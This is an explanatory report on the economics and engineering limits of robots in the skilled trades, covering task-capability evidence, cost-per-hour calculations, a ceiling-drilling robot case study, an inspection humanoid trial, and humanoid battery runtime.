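# Why robots reach the skilled trades more slowly than software reaches offices: batteries, failures, hardware cycles and cost

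## What makes a robot worth hiring for trade work

The skilled trades are manual jobs in which people install, build or repair things on site, such as electrical work, plumbing, bricklaying and operating heavy equipment. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians* profile counts about 821,000 jobs in 2025, and its *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters* profile counts about 504,500 in 2024. Robots do very little of this work, while AI software has moved quickly into jobs done at a computer. Several companies are building humanoids, which are robots with two arms, a torso and usually two legs, designed to work in places and use tools made for people. How soon they could take over trade work depends as much on what an hour of their work costs as on what they can do.

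### Jobs that change from door to door

Suppose a homeowner calls an electrician about a dead wall socket. The electrician drives over, asks when the trouble began, finds the right breaker, tests the circuit with a meter, moves a bookcase, opens the box in the wall and works with whatever wiring the last person left. The repair itself may take ten minutes, but nobody knew beforehand where the fault was, and the next call will involve a different fault in a different building.

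According to official descriptions of the trades, electricians travel between worksites, sometimes work in cramped spaces or at great heights, and often work alone, while plumbers climb ladders, lift heavy materials and are often on call for emergencies. Wiring a new building is often simpler than maintaining an old one, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, because workers can still reach the wires during construction. *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters*, a page in the US government's O*NET OnLine database of occupations, ranks driving and planning slightly above controlling machines among a plumber's activities. A robot that could do only the hand work would still need someone to bring it to the house, talk to the customer and work out what was wrong.

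A factory cell, the fenced area where an industrial robot does its one operation, removes nearly all of this. Engineers arrange for the same part to arrive at the same spot every time, so the robot arm can weld the same joint on a car frame thousands of times without looking for it. An office task is easy because the material is already digital, the program needs no body, and a person can usually throw away a bad draft without consequence. Plumbing offers neither the fixed setup of a factory cell nor the digital material and disposable drafts of an office.

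### What robots could do in 2026

Demonstration videos are a poor guide to whether a robot is worth hiring. A clip may show the one success in a hundred attempts, or a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot can't handle. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for evidence on fourteen tasks, covering success rate, speed, cost and transfer, meaning whether a skill still works with new objects in new places. For each task, it judged the best robot of any shape. It excluded machines that follow a script or work by remote control, which rules out most industrial robots now in use.

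| Epoch AI's grade | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Production deployment | Picking warehouse items of varying weight and fragility; underwater inspection |
| Pilot deployment | Delivering food; transporting a person through a large building |
| Validated in the lab | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects precisely; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
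| Early research stage | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

None of the fourteen is a trade task. The closest are the cable, small-object and furniture tasks, and all three are in the bottom two grades. No robot had attempted the full cable task, which involves working inside a cramped case with poor visibility. One system inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, at 27 seconds each, but the ports were in plain view. A robot at Berkeley came closest to furniture assembly, positioning planks of a single type while a person drove the screws. The best evidence that robots can do this kind of work comes from the Chinese battery maker CATL, whose humanoids plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs, with a reported 99% reliability at human speed. That is a real achievement, because flexible cables are notoriously hard for robots to handle, but these robots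 work in a factory where the battery packs all look alike.

Construction robots do exist. Epoch AI describes most of them as specialised machines for single steps such as demolition, bricklaying or surveying.

In each of the successes in the top rows, either the surroundings suit the robot or small errors do no harm. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks and stows a wide range of goods at close to human speed, in a zone that people do not enter. Roboticists told Epoch that such warehouse systems succeed more than 99% of the time. Navigation tolerates small errors, since a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, though not when it reaches for a glass.

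Epoch found that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. It did not consider this the main obstacle, because a robot can make up for being slow by working 20 hours a day. But at a third of human speed, 20 hours of robot work equals a little under seven hours of a person's work, which is less than an ordinary shift, and at a tenth of human speed it equals two. Such long hours would also be hard to arrange in homes, since few customers would want a plumber, human or robot, in the kitchen for 20 hours.

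### Why a skill seldom carries over to the next building

Epoch identifies transfer, the ability to use a learned skill in a new setting, as the main bottleneck. Most demonstrations show a robot trained on one task in one setting, and in most cases nobody has tested whether it can do the task elsewhere. Such a robot can still be useful to a warehouse operator, but not to a contractor, who works in a new setting on every job.

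Robots are hard to train for manual work because there is no record of forces and finger movements comparable to the text that language models learned from. Video is not an adequate substitute. In Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg points out that footage of people does not reveal their detailed motions, and that converting flat images to three dimensions is very hard. Developers can collect data by recording people as they steer robots by remote control, but this is slow. Training in simulation is fast, but a skill learned there can fail in the real world, where friction, soft materials and odd lighting differ from their simulated versions.

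Companies mostly collect training data for the task at hand. Physical Intelligence, a startup, showed its robots doing ten of the fifteen everyday chores that the roboticist Benjie Holson had set as a challenge in 2025. According to Understanding AI (2026), a newsletter that interviewed many roboticists, turning a sock inside out took 176 successful training examples, or about eight hours of data. Across the chores, the robots succeeded 52% of the time, and on almost all of them they took four to ten times as long as a person. Galbot's pharmacy robot in China needed about five minutes of new training for every product added to the warehouse. That is worthwhile for a box the robot will pick a thousand times, but for a pipe fitting it will handle only once, the training may take longer than the job.

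Understanding AI points out that when a task repeats often enough to justify heavy training, conventional automation usually does it already. That leaves the new robots with work that varies moderately, and most trade jobs vary more than that.

Teaching robots new tasks is also the area where progress has been fastest. In August 2026 the startup Generalist announced a model that can complete a new task after a single human demonstration. Soon afterwards Skild AI reported the same from a single video, on tasks up to ten minutes long. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, Physical Intelligence's model π0.7 nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer without training on that task. Needing one demonstration instead of 176 greatly reduces the cost of teaching a robot, so these results are central to the case for quick displacement.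 These advances help least with hidden conditions, because nobody can demonstrate a repair before the fault has been found.

Job length is a separate problem. The best demonstrations involve tasks that take a person a few minutes, while rewiring a room takes hours and depends on remembering what is already done. Physical Intelligence's most recent model could keep track of up to 15 minutes of its own activity. Theophile Gervet, president of the startup Genesis AI, is not worried, because he expects robotics firms to supply the five- and ten-minute skills and general-purpose AI to do the planning. That is plausible, given how good general-purpose AI has become at long tasks on a computer, but the planning may be hard to separate from the physical skills. A plumber who feels a thread start to strip changes the plan, and a planning model cannot do the same if it never receives that information.

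Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, lists what a broadly capable robot worker would still need, starting with better hands. A human hand has roughly two dozen degrees of freedom (separate ways in which its joints can move) and about 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands have as many as 27 degrees of freedom, and some robot fingertips hold thousands of sensors, but no robot hand combines flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability, and the tiny sensors do not stand up to heavy use. Robots also need better vision to pick an object out of clutter and judge where to grasp it or where to put a foot. They have to plan around surprises such as a stuck bolt, and Newman gives plumbing a bathroom as an example of planning at a scale they have yet to reach. They also need to know the context of a job, such as where the supplies are and what the customer wants. The remaining problems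 include strength, endurance, electrical power for the onboard computers and the risk of falling. Wheels ease these four problems, but wheeled robots struggle with stairs and clutter, which are common on building sites.

### The cost of a human-equivalent hour

Being able to do a task is not enough. Mohan Rajesh Elara, in The Straits Times' *The hardest thing for a robot to do is become useful* (2026), proposes a plainer test: does the robot turn up every day and do the work reliably and economically? A simple formula puts a number on this. It divides all the yearly costs of a robot by the hours that a person would need for the same output:

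**Cost per human-equivalent hour = (yearly purchase cost + maintenance + supervision) ÷ (hours worked × uptime × speed relative to a person)**

The yearly purchase cost is the price divided by the years of service. "Hours worked" are the hours the owner schedules the robot for paid jobs, and uptime is the share of those hours when it can work. Overheating alone can cut uptime sharply. Operators of the Unitree G1, a popular low-cost humanoid, got five to 15 minutes of work from it before a ten-minute rest, which caps uptime at between 33% and 60%.

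Supervision costs cover interventions, when a person must pause, reset, correct or rescue the robot. If an operator steers every movement remotely, each robot needs its own operator and most of the labour saving disappears. Edwards (2026), in *Humanoids won’t scale on factory floors until costs drop*, argues that one person can oversee 50 or more robots by stepping in only when something unusual happens. Edwards is the technology chief of a company that develops this kind of system for parcel warehouses, but still expects that robots will always need some human help. Robots in one warehouse are also easier to rescue than robots spread across basements in different buildings.

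A hypothetical but reasonable robot might cost $100,000, last three years and need maintenance worth 10% of its price each year. One person paid $40 an hour watches five robots, so supervision costs $8 an hour per robot. The robot has 85% uptime and works at a third of human speed, the favourable end of Epoch's range. If it is scheduled for 4,000 hours a year, roughly two full shifts, it costs $33,333 for purchase, $10,000 for maintenance and $32,000 for supervision, or $75,333 a year in all. It produces 4,000 × 0.85 × ⅓, or about 1,133, human-equivalent hours of work, at about $66 each.

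| Illustrative case | Yearly cost | Human-equivalent hours | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 robot, 4,000 hours | $75,333 | 1,133 | $66 |
| Same robot, 1,500 hours | $55,333 | 425 | $130 |
| $20,000 robot, 4,000 hours | $40,667 | 1,133 | $36 |
| $20,000 robot, 1,500 hours | $20,667 | 425 | $49 |
| $100,000 robot, 4,000 hours, no supervision | $43,333 | 1,133 | $38 |
| $100,000 robot, 4,000 hours, full human speed | $75,333 | 3,400 | $22 |

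Cutting the robot's price by four fifths lowers the cost per human-equivalent hour from $66 to $36. Eliminating supervision lowers it almost as much, and tripling the robot's speed lowers it considerably more. Even a free robot that needed no maintenance would cost $28 per human-equivalent hour at these settings. It would work at a third of human speed, so getting one hour's output would mean paying the supervisor for three hours, plus a little more for downtime.

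The second row should worry anyone selling robots to plumbers, because the cost of each human-equivalent hour nearly doubles when scheduled hours fall from 4,000 to 1,500. Utilisation is the share of the year a robot spends on paid work, excluding transport, set-up, charging, repair and waiting. It falls from about 39% for the two-shift robot to about 15% at 1,500 scheduled hours. Short jobs at scattered addresses and batteries that need frequent charging push a robot towards the lower figure. Price matters more at low utilisation because the purchase cost is spread over fewer hours. The cheap robot saves $30 per human-equivalent hour at 4,000 hours and about $82 at 1,500.

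The formula understates the robot's cost because it leaves out insurance, damage and setting the machine up for a new site. Understanding AI reports that a robot's sticker price has historically been well under half the total cost of deploying it. Doubling the upfront cost in the first row to $200,000, with everything else the same, raises the result from $66 to about $96.

### What the robot has to beat

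The median electrician in the United States earned $30.38 an hour in May 2025, or $63,190 a year. Plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters earned about the same, with a median of $30.27 an hour in May 2024. Employers pay more than this because the wage figures exclude overtime and the employer's cost of benefits (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Occupational Employment and Wages*, 2026). If we assume for illustration that these and other charges add 40%, an electrician costs about $43 an hour.

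The $100,000 robot costs more than an electrician's $43 an hour whether it works two shifts or 1,500 hours. The $20,000 robot costs less if it works two shifts but more if it works 1,500 hours. This comparison assumes the robot can do an electrician's work, which it cannot do in 2026. The tasks it is closest to being able to do are fetching, carrying and holding, which helpers do for lower pay. Plumbers' and pipefitters' helpers earned an average of $43,730 a year in May 2025, or about $21 an hour.

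Real prices run from $13,500 for the Unitree G1 to around $130,000 for Figure 03, a humanoid from the American company Figure, and an estimated $300,000–500,000 for Stretch, Boston Dynamics' machine for unloading boxes. The best check on the worked example comes from Agility Robotics, which went public in November 2026 and makes Digit, a humanoid that carries containers in warehouses. *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype* (Black, 2026) reports that customers have signed three-year contracts for 1,000 robots at about $100,000 per robot per year. The Robot Report cites a similar rate of $8,500 a month from the company's filing and includes Agility's caution that actual pricing and utilisation could differ.

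That is more than twice the $43,333 a year that the example allows for purchase and maintenance together. If the fee covers maintenance and the robot needs no supervision, a Digit with 4,000 scheduled hours a year and 85% uptime would cost $88 per human-equivalent hour at a third of human speed, or $29 at full human speed. At this price, the robot has to work at close to a person's pace, over two shifts, to compete with a tradesperson's wage. A warehouse may be able to offer those conditions, but a plumbing firm with four vans probably can't.

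### One more copy and one more robot

Once a software company has a program that can do an office task, it pays only for the computing power to run another copy, whereas a company that wants another robot has to buy motors, gearboxes, sensors and a battery and assemble them. Agility's previous model of Digit contained $125,000 of materials, which Black calls a mismatch with the $100,000 yearly fee. The comparison is a little harsh, since a three-year contract brings in $300,000, but that money also has to cover assembly, servicing and research.

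As with other software, a company can send a better model to its whole fleet of robots overnight, and a skill that one robot has learned can spread to thousands. Software updates do not repair physical faults, however. After longer in service than any laboratory demonstration would last, some of Agility's robots began to fall over when they crouched, but worked normally once they stood up again. Engineers traced the fault to a circuit board in the leg that flexed over thousands of steps until crouching pulled a cable loose.

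Several barriers can therefore keep a robot that can perform a trade task from being worth hiring, and most of them affect some part of the formula. A machine that drills ceilings does only some of the tasks in a job, so a tradesperson still has to come. Battery weight limits how long a humanoid such as Figure 03 can work. Breakdowns and interventions lower uptime and raise supervision costs, as they did for Figure's previous model during eleven months in a BMW factory. A bricklaying machine needs enough work to recover its capital cost. The formula leaves out the cost of errors that cause an injury, a fire or a flooded building. It also leaves out time: changing the hardware of a robot like Tesla's Optimus takes far longer than changing its software, and manufacturers still have to build a fleet once a design works. Autonomous excavators avoid several of these difficulties because contractors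 already own the machines and buy fuel for them.

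## Robots on building sites now: a ceiling drill and an inspection humanoid

Small machines that repeat a single job have had the most success on building sites, though better technology is starting to change that, according to *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* (Thibault, 2026). In a contractor survey by the research firm BuiltWorlds (2026), 79% of firms used site robots to some degree, up from 29% a year earlier. Some of that jump probably reflects who answered the survey, and 32% had only tried a robot out. BuiltWorlds' *2026 Equipment & Robotics* (2026) lists the main uses as layout (45%), which means marking where walls and pipes will go, and scanning or documenting the building (35%). No other use exceeds 6%. Most of these robots therefore measure and record. Hilti's Jaibot is one of the few that do physical trade work.

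### How the Jaibot drills a ceiling

Electricians, plumbers and ventilation fitters hang cable trays, pipes and ducts from anchors in the ceiling. In a concrete building, each anchor needs a hole. Working by hand, someone measures and marks each spot, then drills overhead in noise and dust. In late 2020 Hilti, a toolmaker from Liechtenstein, introduced the Jaibot, a robot that marks and drills the holes.

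In an office, a designer enters the position, depth and diameter of every hole in the digital building model, a three-dimensional plan that the trades share, and uploads the data to Hilti's cloud service. On site, the operator loads the job onto a tablet and sets up a total station, a surveying instrument that measures angles and distances. The instrument locates the robot in the building by sighting on control points that a surveyor has already marked.

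The operator then steers the robot to its first position, where its arm drills every hole it can reach before the operator moves it on. *Implementation of a Robotic System for Overhead Drilling Operations* (Xu, Holgate and colleagues, 2021) gives its reach as 2.65 to 5 metres above the floor and its positioning accuracy as within 5 millimetres. A built-in vacuum removes the dust, and the robot logs each finished hole. Hilti's *BIM-powered robotics for MEP Overhead Drilling Works* gives the robot's battery life as up to eight hours, so a charge can last a shift. A second version, launched in 2022, measures depth better and can drill ceilings of corrugated metal deck, according to Liechtenstein Marketing's *Hilti launches new drilling robot* (2022).

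A person still has to change the drill bits, steer around obstacles and deal with the holes that fail. The robot alerts the operator if it can't reach the planned depth, for instance because it hit a steel reinforcing bar. But it can't detect when the building differs from the model, so it will keep drilling holes in the wrong places. Installers then have to fit the anchors and hang everything from them.

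### Nine days in a Dubai tower

The most detailed public record of the Jaibot at work comes from September 2020 at One Za'abeel, a pair of skyscrapers in Dubai. The main contractor first compared the robot with manual drilling in the basement, then used it on four upper floors. Xu and colleagues analysed nine days of logs from those floors, in which the robot attempted 1,537 holes and failed on 96.

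| | By hand, basement test | Jaibot, basement test | Jaibot, upper floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per hole | 270 | 72 | 86.5 |
| Good holes per day | about 107 | 400 | 160 |
| Cost per hole | $1.59 | $1.70 | $4.25 |

The last cost is calculated from the basement rent of 2,500 dirhams (about $680) a day and assumes the contractor paid only for the nine days of drilling. Those days were spread over almost three weeks, so the true cost may well be higher.

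The robot was only slightly slower per hole upstairs than in the basement, but it drilled far fewer holes there because it ran for an average of 3.9 hours a day. Other trades' work was in the way, the design kept changing, and nobody could start drilling until everyone had approved the drawings. The robot also had to go in first, which held up the trades behind it. It averaged 126 seconds per hole on its shortest day, when it ran for under two hours, and 85 seconds on a seven-hour day. Nine days are too few to prove a pattern, but on a short day the time spent on resetting and calibration is spread over fewer holes.

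These figures exclude the time spent preparing the model, coordinating the trades and setting up the equipment. Some of that work recurs on every project. Cynthia Brosque, who researches construction robots, told Sukel (2025) that contractors also have to plan how to charge a robot, where to store it and how to move it back and forth.

### The task-share limit

Suppose installing the pipes and cables in a building takes 1,000 hours, of which drilling takes 10%. A robot that did all the drilling instantly would save 100 hours. The crew could then do about 11% more installations in the same time (1,000 ÷ 900), and no improvement to the drill could raise that figure. Speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part used to take, a principle computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

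A real robot saves less, because its own demands on people's time have to come off the total:

**Hours saved = (total hours × task's share × fraction the robot completes) − hours spent operating, moving and setting up the robot**

At the manual speed in Dubai, 100 hours of drilling is about 1,333 holes. If the robot fails on 6% of the holes, as it did there, it replaces about 94 hours of manual drilling. The operator spends 30 hours running it. If delivery, control points, preparing the file and clearing the floor take another 20 hours, an assumed figure, the saving is about 44 hours, or 4.4% of the installation.

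A faster robot would make little difference here. In September 2025 the BauBot, a rival machine from the German fastener company Fischer, set a record of 3,717 holes in 24 hours, according to Equipment World's *Baubot Robot Breaks Guinness World Record for Most Holes Drilled* (2025). That is one hole every 23 seconds, almost four times the Jaibot's pace in Dubai. If the Jaibot could match that pace on a working site, the saving in the example would rise from 44 hours to about 66, but set-up would still take 20 hours.

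One robot can stay busy by serving several crews, but each crew saves at most 10% of its own hours. For an electrician who drills for four hours a week, the Jaibot removes a tiring part of the job and leaves the other 36 hours. Drilling is the whole job for a manual driller, however, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the robot takes work away from these workers.

### How many holes pay for the set-up

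In Dubai, the robot and its operator drilled each good hole 183.5 seconds faster than a person would have. The labour time saved therefore makes up for twenty hours of set-up after about 390 holes. A large office floor could easily need that many, but a bathroom might need only a dozen.

Rent greatly raises the number of holes the robot must drill to break even. Hilti's US terms set a normal minimum rental of one month, or 20 working days, which would cost about $13,600 at the Dubai rate. If an electrician's time costs $43 an hour, as in the earlier wage comparison, each hole saves about $2.19. Covering the rent and set-up then takes roughly 6,600 good holes in the month, or 330 a day. The monthly total is equivalent to about seven and a half floors of the Dubai tower.

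The robot could drill that many at its basement pace of 400 holes a day, and the contractor would come out about $4,400 ahead. At the 160 a day it managed upstairs, the labour savings would cover less than half of the rent. The example favours the robot by counting the operator's time only while the machine is running.

Older US estimates, from around 2021, gave a similar result for a three-storey health centre in Phoenix with 10,000 ceiling holes. The Jaibot would cut drilling labour from 1,840 hours to 437, but with rent of $15,000 a month, the total cost would still be about 6% higher than manual drilling at a wage of $30 an hour. As an alternative to the robot, the builder could cast metal inserts into the concrete before it set, as it often did, leaving only about 5% of the holes to drill.

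Those estimates were part of a comparison of ten construction technologies. Six lowered the cost of a task, and four, including the Jaibot, raised it. Nearly every robot needed its own operator close by. The comparison is out of date because it used data from early 2021 and several of the machines have improved since.

Drilling robots are nevertheless used regularly, mostly on big projects that need thousands of similar holes. Global Construction Review's *Driller bots relieve workers on major projects* describes BauBots drilling nearly 9,000 holes in a German motorway tunnel and nearly 5,000 in the ceilings of an apartment block in Utrecht. The Construction Index's *Fischer robots at work in Frankfurt* (2026) reports that Fischer's robots were drilling in a Frankfurt office building in June 2026. Hilti lists many Jaibot projects around the world but does not say how many machines are in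 use.

Some contractors want robots for reasons other than saving money. In the BuiltWorlds survey, 39% of firms gave greater accuracy as a reason for using robots, 32% gave less manual effort, and only 16% gave lower project costs. A robot that spares people weeks of overhead drilling may be worth paying for even if it saves no money.

### A humanoid with a camera

In April 2026 the British contractor Tilbury Douglas put a humanoid on a live building site. The robot, which the company named Douglas, is a Unitree G1, the low-cost model that overheated quickly for other operators. It is 130 centimetres tall, weighs about 35 kilograms and carries an extra computer on its back for mapping and recognising objects. In Construction Management's *‘With any AI you need human oversight’*, the technical director, Mark Buckle, said the robot cost about as much as a normal family car.

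The inspection humanoid walks around the site and collects data. Bricks & Bytes' *The Industry That Needs Humanoid Robots Most Is the Hardest One*, a newsletter article about the project, describes three tasks: photographing progress, laser-scanning the building so that software can compare the result with the digital model, and looking for hazards such as trailing cables. People then check its reports. It does no drilling, lifting or fitting, and it does not work at night or unsupervised. During the trials it walked autonomously only in a test area in Birmingham. Anywhere else, a handler went with it, and there was a large emergency stop button.

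Tilbury Douglas (2026) expected the robot to save an average of 40 hours a month. According to Bricks & Bytes, site engineers had been spending one to two hours a day on these rounds, or 20 to 40 hours in a month of 20 working days. The forecast therefore looks optimistic unless more than one engineer is involved, because the robot would have to take over nearly all of the walking and recording. It also can't include the handler's time, because anyone who had to walk beside the robot for the whole round could carry the camera instead.

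Buckle concluded that AI will always need human oversight and that a robot cannot replace a site manager's 20 years of experience. A contractor that wants its workforce to accept a robot has good reason to say this, but Buckle also describes specific limits. The battery lasts about two hours, which Buckle calls "probably the main limitation", so the team keeps charged spares ready to swap in. Stability is also still a slight problem. The robot weighs 35 kilograms and could damage plasterboard or walk through a pane of glass, and the company was still working out with its insurers who would be liable for an accident.

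Inspection avoids most of what makes trade work hard for a robot. Taking photographs requires no gripping or pushing. The robot can retake a blurred photograph, whereas a hole drilled in the wrong place needs repair, and one that goes through a hidden pipe can flood the floor below. An inspection robot can still fall on someone, but its task gives it few other ways to do harm. Shimizu, one of Japan's largest contractors, has started with inspection. *Japan’s Shimizu tests humanoid AI robots on site* (Quirke, 2026) reports that the company's humanoid carries a camera along a preset route at one metre per second, through the site of what will be the country's tallest building.

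### Could a general-purpose robot escape the limit?

A machine that only drills can save no more than the time an installer spends drilling. A humanoid that could drill the holes, fit the anchors, hang the trays and pull the cables could save time on all four tasks, with only one delivery and one set-up. If those tasks made up 60% of an installer's hours, the most it could save would be 60%, compared with 10% for the drilling machine. This is a sound argument for building humanoids for the trades, and the best one.

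There is some evidence that one robot can learn many construction tasks. A team at Syracuse University built a system with which a humanoid carried out 30 different skills by watching construction workers and copying their movements. Shimizu plans to have its robots learn painting from human workers. Together with the models that can learn a task from a single demonstration, these projects suggest that robots will not stay limited to one task each. But copying the movements of a skill is much easier than finishing a floor of pipework that passes inspection, and neither Shimizu's humanoid nor Tilbury Douglas's did any trade work in the 2026 trials.

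Reach and strength also matter. The lowest ceiling the Jaibot's arm can work on is 2.65 metres high, about twice the height of the Unitree G1, which would have to climb something to drill there. Bricks & Bytes lists ladders, scaffolding and cramped service spaces among the places humanoids still handle poorly. A bigger humanoid could reach higher, but it would cost more and do more damage if it fell.

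Foundamental's *Kairotic Collapse* (2025) predicts that humanoids will arrive on sites as generalists and then narrow to a few frequent tasks, because contractors prefer specialists, whether human or robot. The forecast comes from an investor in the sector and has little field data behind it so far. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots in the construction industry* suggests that large-scale use may be a decade away, partly because humanoids struggle on busy, changeable sites, but adds that recent advances could bring it forward.

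A record of one robot doing several trade tasks on a real job, with its handler's hours counted, would settle the question. As long as a humanoid works more slowly than a person and needs a handler beside it throughout, it takes up more of the handler's hours than it saves in trade work, and giving it more tasks would increase the number of hours lost.

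## Figure 03's battery: how weight limits the working day

Figure lists its Figure 03 humanoid at 61 kilograms, with a payload of 20 kilograms and a runtime of five hours on one battery charge. According to Figure's *F.03 Battery Development*, the battery stores 2.3 kilowatt-hours (kWh), enough for five hours "at peak performance", and charges at 2 kilowatts.

Figure 03's 2.3 kWh battery lasts five hours, so the robot draws an average of 460 watts. A full charge at 2 kilowatts takes about 70 minutes, and probably a little longer because batteries charge more slowly as they fill up. At an assumed 20 cents per kWh, an hour of work uses about 9 cents of electricity. If the robot works at a third of human speed, electricity costs 28 cents per human-equivalent hour, compared with the $43 or so that an employer pays for an electrician. Electricity would be a minor expense even at ten times the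 price. The bigger problem is that the robot stops after five hours, and a battery that lasts longer also weighs more.

### Makers' claims about runtime

Five hours is a long runtime for a full-size humanoid. In July 2026 critics complained that a $146,000 companion robot from the Chinese company UBTECH ran for only two to four hours. UBTECH replied that this was typical of the industry, according to TechNode's *UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four* (2026). Hawkins (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Batteries* that the battery maker LG Energy Solution gives the same range and contrasts it with industrial shifts of eight to twelve hours. TechRadar's *The 8 hour challenge* reports that most robots with lithium-ion batteries run for only one to two hours.

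The table compares Figure 03 with three other machines from 2026. All the numbers are manufacturers' claims, taken from Boston Dynamics (2026) for Atlas, 智东西's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026) for Digit 5 and TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026) for the Walker S3.

| Robot | Weight | Claimed runtime | When the battery runs low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 03 | 61 kg | 5 hours | Charges for about 70 minutes |
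| Atlas | 90 kg | 4 hours, or 2 with heavy lifting | Changes its own battery in 3 minutes |
| Digit 5 | 129 kg | 1.5 hours | Charges for 9 minutes |
| Walker S3 | 59.3 kg | Up to 8 hours | Takes a fresh battery without shutting down |

Atlas has the most useful entry for trade work because Boston Dynamics gives a separate runtime for heavy lifting, which is half the normal one. Figure does not define "peak performance". The research firm TrendForce, cited by I-Connect007, says Tesla's Optimus Gen 2 also has a 2.3 kWh battery but runs for only about two hours in motion. That implies an average power draw of about 1,150 watts, two and a half times Figure 03's. Figure's robot may be more efficient, or its five hours may involve much lighter work.

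It is also unclear whether the Walker S3 can work for eight hours on one charge. TechNode reports eight hours "on a charge", but *UBTech's Walker S3 Humanoid Works Eight-Hour Shifts and Swaps Batteries* (Faisal, 2026) describes eight-hour shifts on two batteries that swap in 30 seconds, which could mean that the robot needs fresh batteries during a shift. Tilbury Douglas's inspection robot, the much smaller Unitree G1, ran for about two hours on a building site.

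### Where the power goes

In *X2-N*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a smaller humanoid, a 30.7-kilogram robot that can walk on flat feet or roll on wheels, and measured the voltage and current at its battery. Standing still for five minutes, it drew 74 watts, although its joints did less than half a watt of mechanical work. The rest went to the computer, the communications equipment, the motor electronics and holding the body up. Walking at 0.4 to 1 metre per second took between 128 and 173 watts, roughly half of which the robot would have used standing still.

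Other robots also use up their batteries while they wait, for instance when a plumber stops to think. Deniz, Vega and colleagues (2026), in *Identification of a Physics-Based Electrical Power Consumption Model for the Unitree G1*, measured 135 watts for a G1 at rest. In *Stay Seated* (2026), a humanoid drew 111 watts standing and 101 watts sitting. Each figure comes from a single one-minute trial, but if they hold, a 421 watt-hour battery would last 3.8 hours with the robot standing and just under 4.2 with it sitting.

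Motors use the most energy in robots of all kinds, followed by computing, according to *Energy Efficiency in Robotics Software* (2025), a review of studies from 2020 to 2024. Humanoids use some of their motor power just to hold their posture. When Ning and colleagues' robot rolled along with its knees bent, it drew 12 to 18 watts more than with its knees straight, because the motors had to carry weight that straight legs would have supported.

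Arms waste most of the power they use. Deniz and colleagues moved a G1's left arm through about 900 different motions and fitted a model to the power it drew. In a test on 46 further motions, only about 10% of the arm's power went into mechanical work, while about 42% heated the motors' copper windings and 38% went to friction that rises with speed. The loss in the windings grows with the square of the turning force, so heavy tools drain a battery quickly. Based on the team's coefficient for the shoulder, holding a 2-kilogram drill still at 40 centimetres from the joint would take about 26 watts, and a 4-kilogram drill would take about 103. These estimates ignore the weight of the arm, and the second is well beyond the range the team tested.

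Human muscles seem to be more efficient than robot joints. *Humanoid Motion Scripting with Postural Synergies* (2025) found that in simulations of the same movements, muscles were 3.3 times as efficient on average, with the largest gaps in whole-body movements such as squatting and jumping. The simulations left out contact forces, so the exact ratio is unreliable.

Nearly all of this power ends up as heat inside the robot. Ning and colleagues found that poor cooling reduced the force available at the ankles and contributed to some failures. The G1 also has to rest so often because it overheats, which a bigger battery would not fix.

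Short bursts of power cause another problem. Ning and colleagues' robot averaged 133 watts at its slowest walk but peaked at over 1,000. Hawkins explains that if a battery is designed only to store as much energy as possible, its voltage may drop during such a burst, which can shut off the robot's controllers. Designers therefore can't choose cells by energy per kilogram alone.

### Batteries, diesel and body fat

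Specific energy is the energy a battery stores relative to its weight, measured in watt-hours per kilogram (Wh/kg). A battery pack has a lower specific energy than its cells because the casing, wiring and cooling add weight but store no energy. Boston Dynamics (2020) lists the pack of its four-legged robot Spot at 605 watt-hours and 4.2 kilograms, which works out at 144 Wh/kg.

Figure says it has raised its batteries' energy density by 94% over three generations, but it does not give the current pack's weight. The calculations below assume 200 Wh/kg for the whole pack. At that density, Figure 03's battery would weigh 11.5 kilograms, almost a fifth of the robot's total weight, and the rest of the robot would weigh about 50 kilograms.

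An eight-hour shift at 460 watts uses 3.7 kWh. The next table shows how much of each energy store would hold that much energy, using textbook values for fat and diesel.

| Energy store | Specific energy | Weight holding 3.7 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Spot's battery pack, 2020 | 144 Wh/kg | 26 kg |
| Assumed humanoid pack, 2026 | 200 Wh/kg | 18 kg |
| Body fat | about 9,000 Wh/kg | 0.4 kg |
| Diesel | about 12,000 Wh/kg | 0.3 kg |

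Comparing energy per kilogram overstates the advantage of fat and diesel, because muscles turn only about a quarter of their fuel into work and a small diesel engine perhaps a third. Even after those losses, fat provides about ten times as much usable energy per kilogram as the battery stores, and diesel about twenty times. Diesel works well for excavators, but an engine's fumes, noise and weight rule it out for a humanoid in someone's kitchen.

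Someone doing fairly heavy manual work burns 300 to 400 watts of food energy, which is not much less power than Figure 03 uses. People have the advantage of lighter energy storage. Eight hours of work at 400 watts uses about 360 grams of fat, which they can replace by eating lunch.

### What an extra kilogram of battery buys

The basic relationship is simple:

**Runtime = e × m ÷ P**

Here *e* is the specific energy of the pack, *m* is its mass and *P* is the robot's average power. At 200 Wh/kg and 460 watts, each kilogram of battery provides 26 minutes of work. If the extra weight did not change the power, an eight-hour shift would need 460 × 8 ÷ 200, or about 18 kilograms of battery.

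But a heavier robot needs more power to move and hold itself up. Suppose that power grows in proportion to total mass, and call the mass of the robot without its battery *M*, here 50 kilograms. Figure 03 then uses about 7.5 watts per kilogram, and its runtime is:

**Runtime = e × m ÷ (7.5 × (M + m))**

Each added kilogram of battery extends runtime, but by less than the one before. One more kilogram adds 21 minutes with today's assumed pack and 16 minutes with the 21-kilogram pack needed for an eight-hour shift. Runtime can never exceed about 27 hours, and only a robot made almost entirely of battery would come close.

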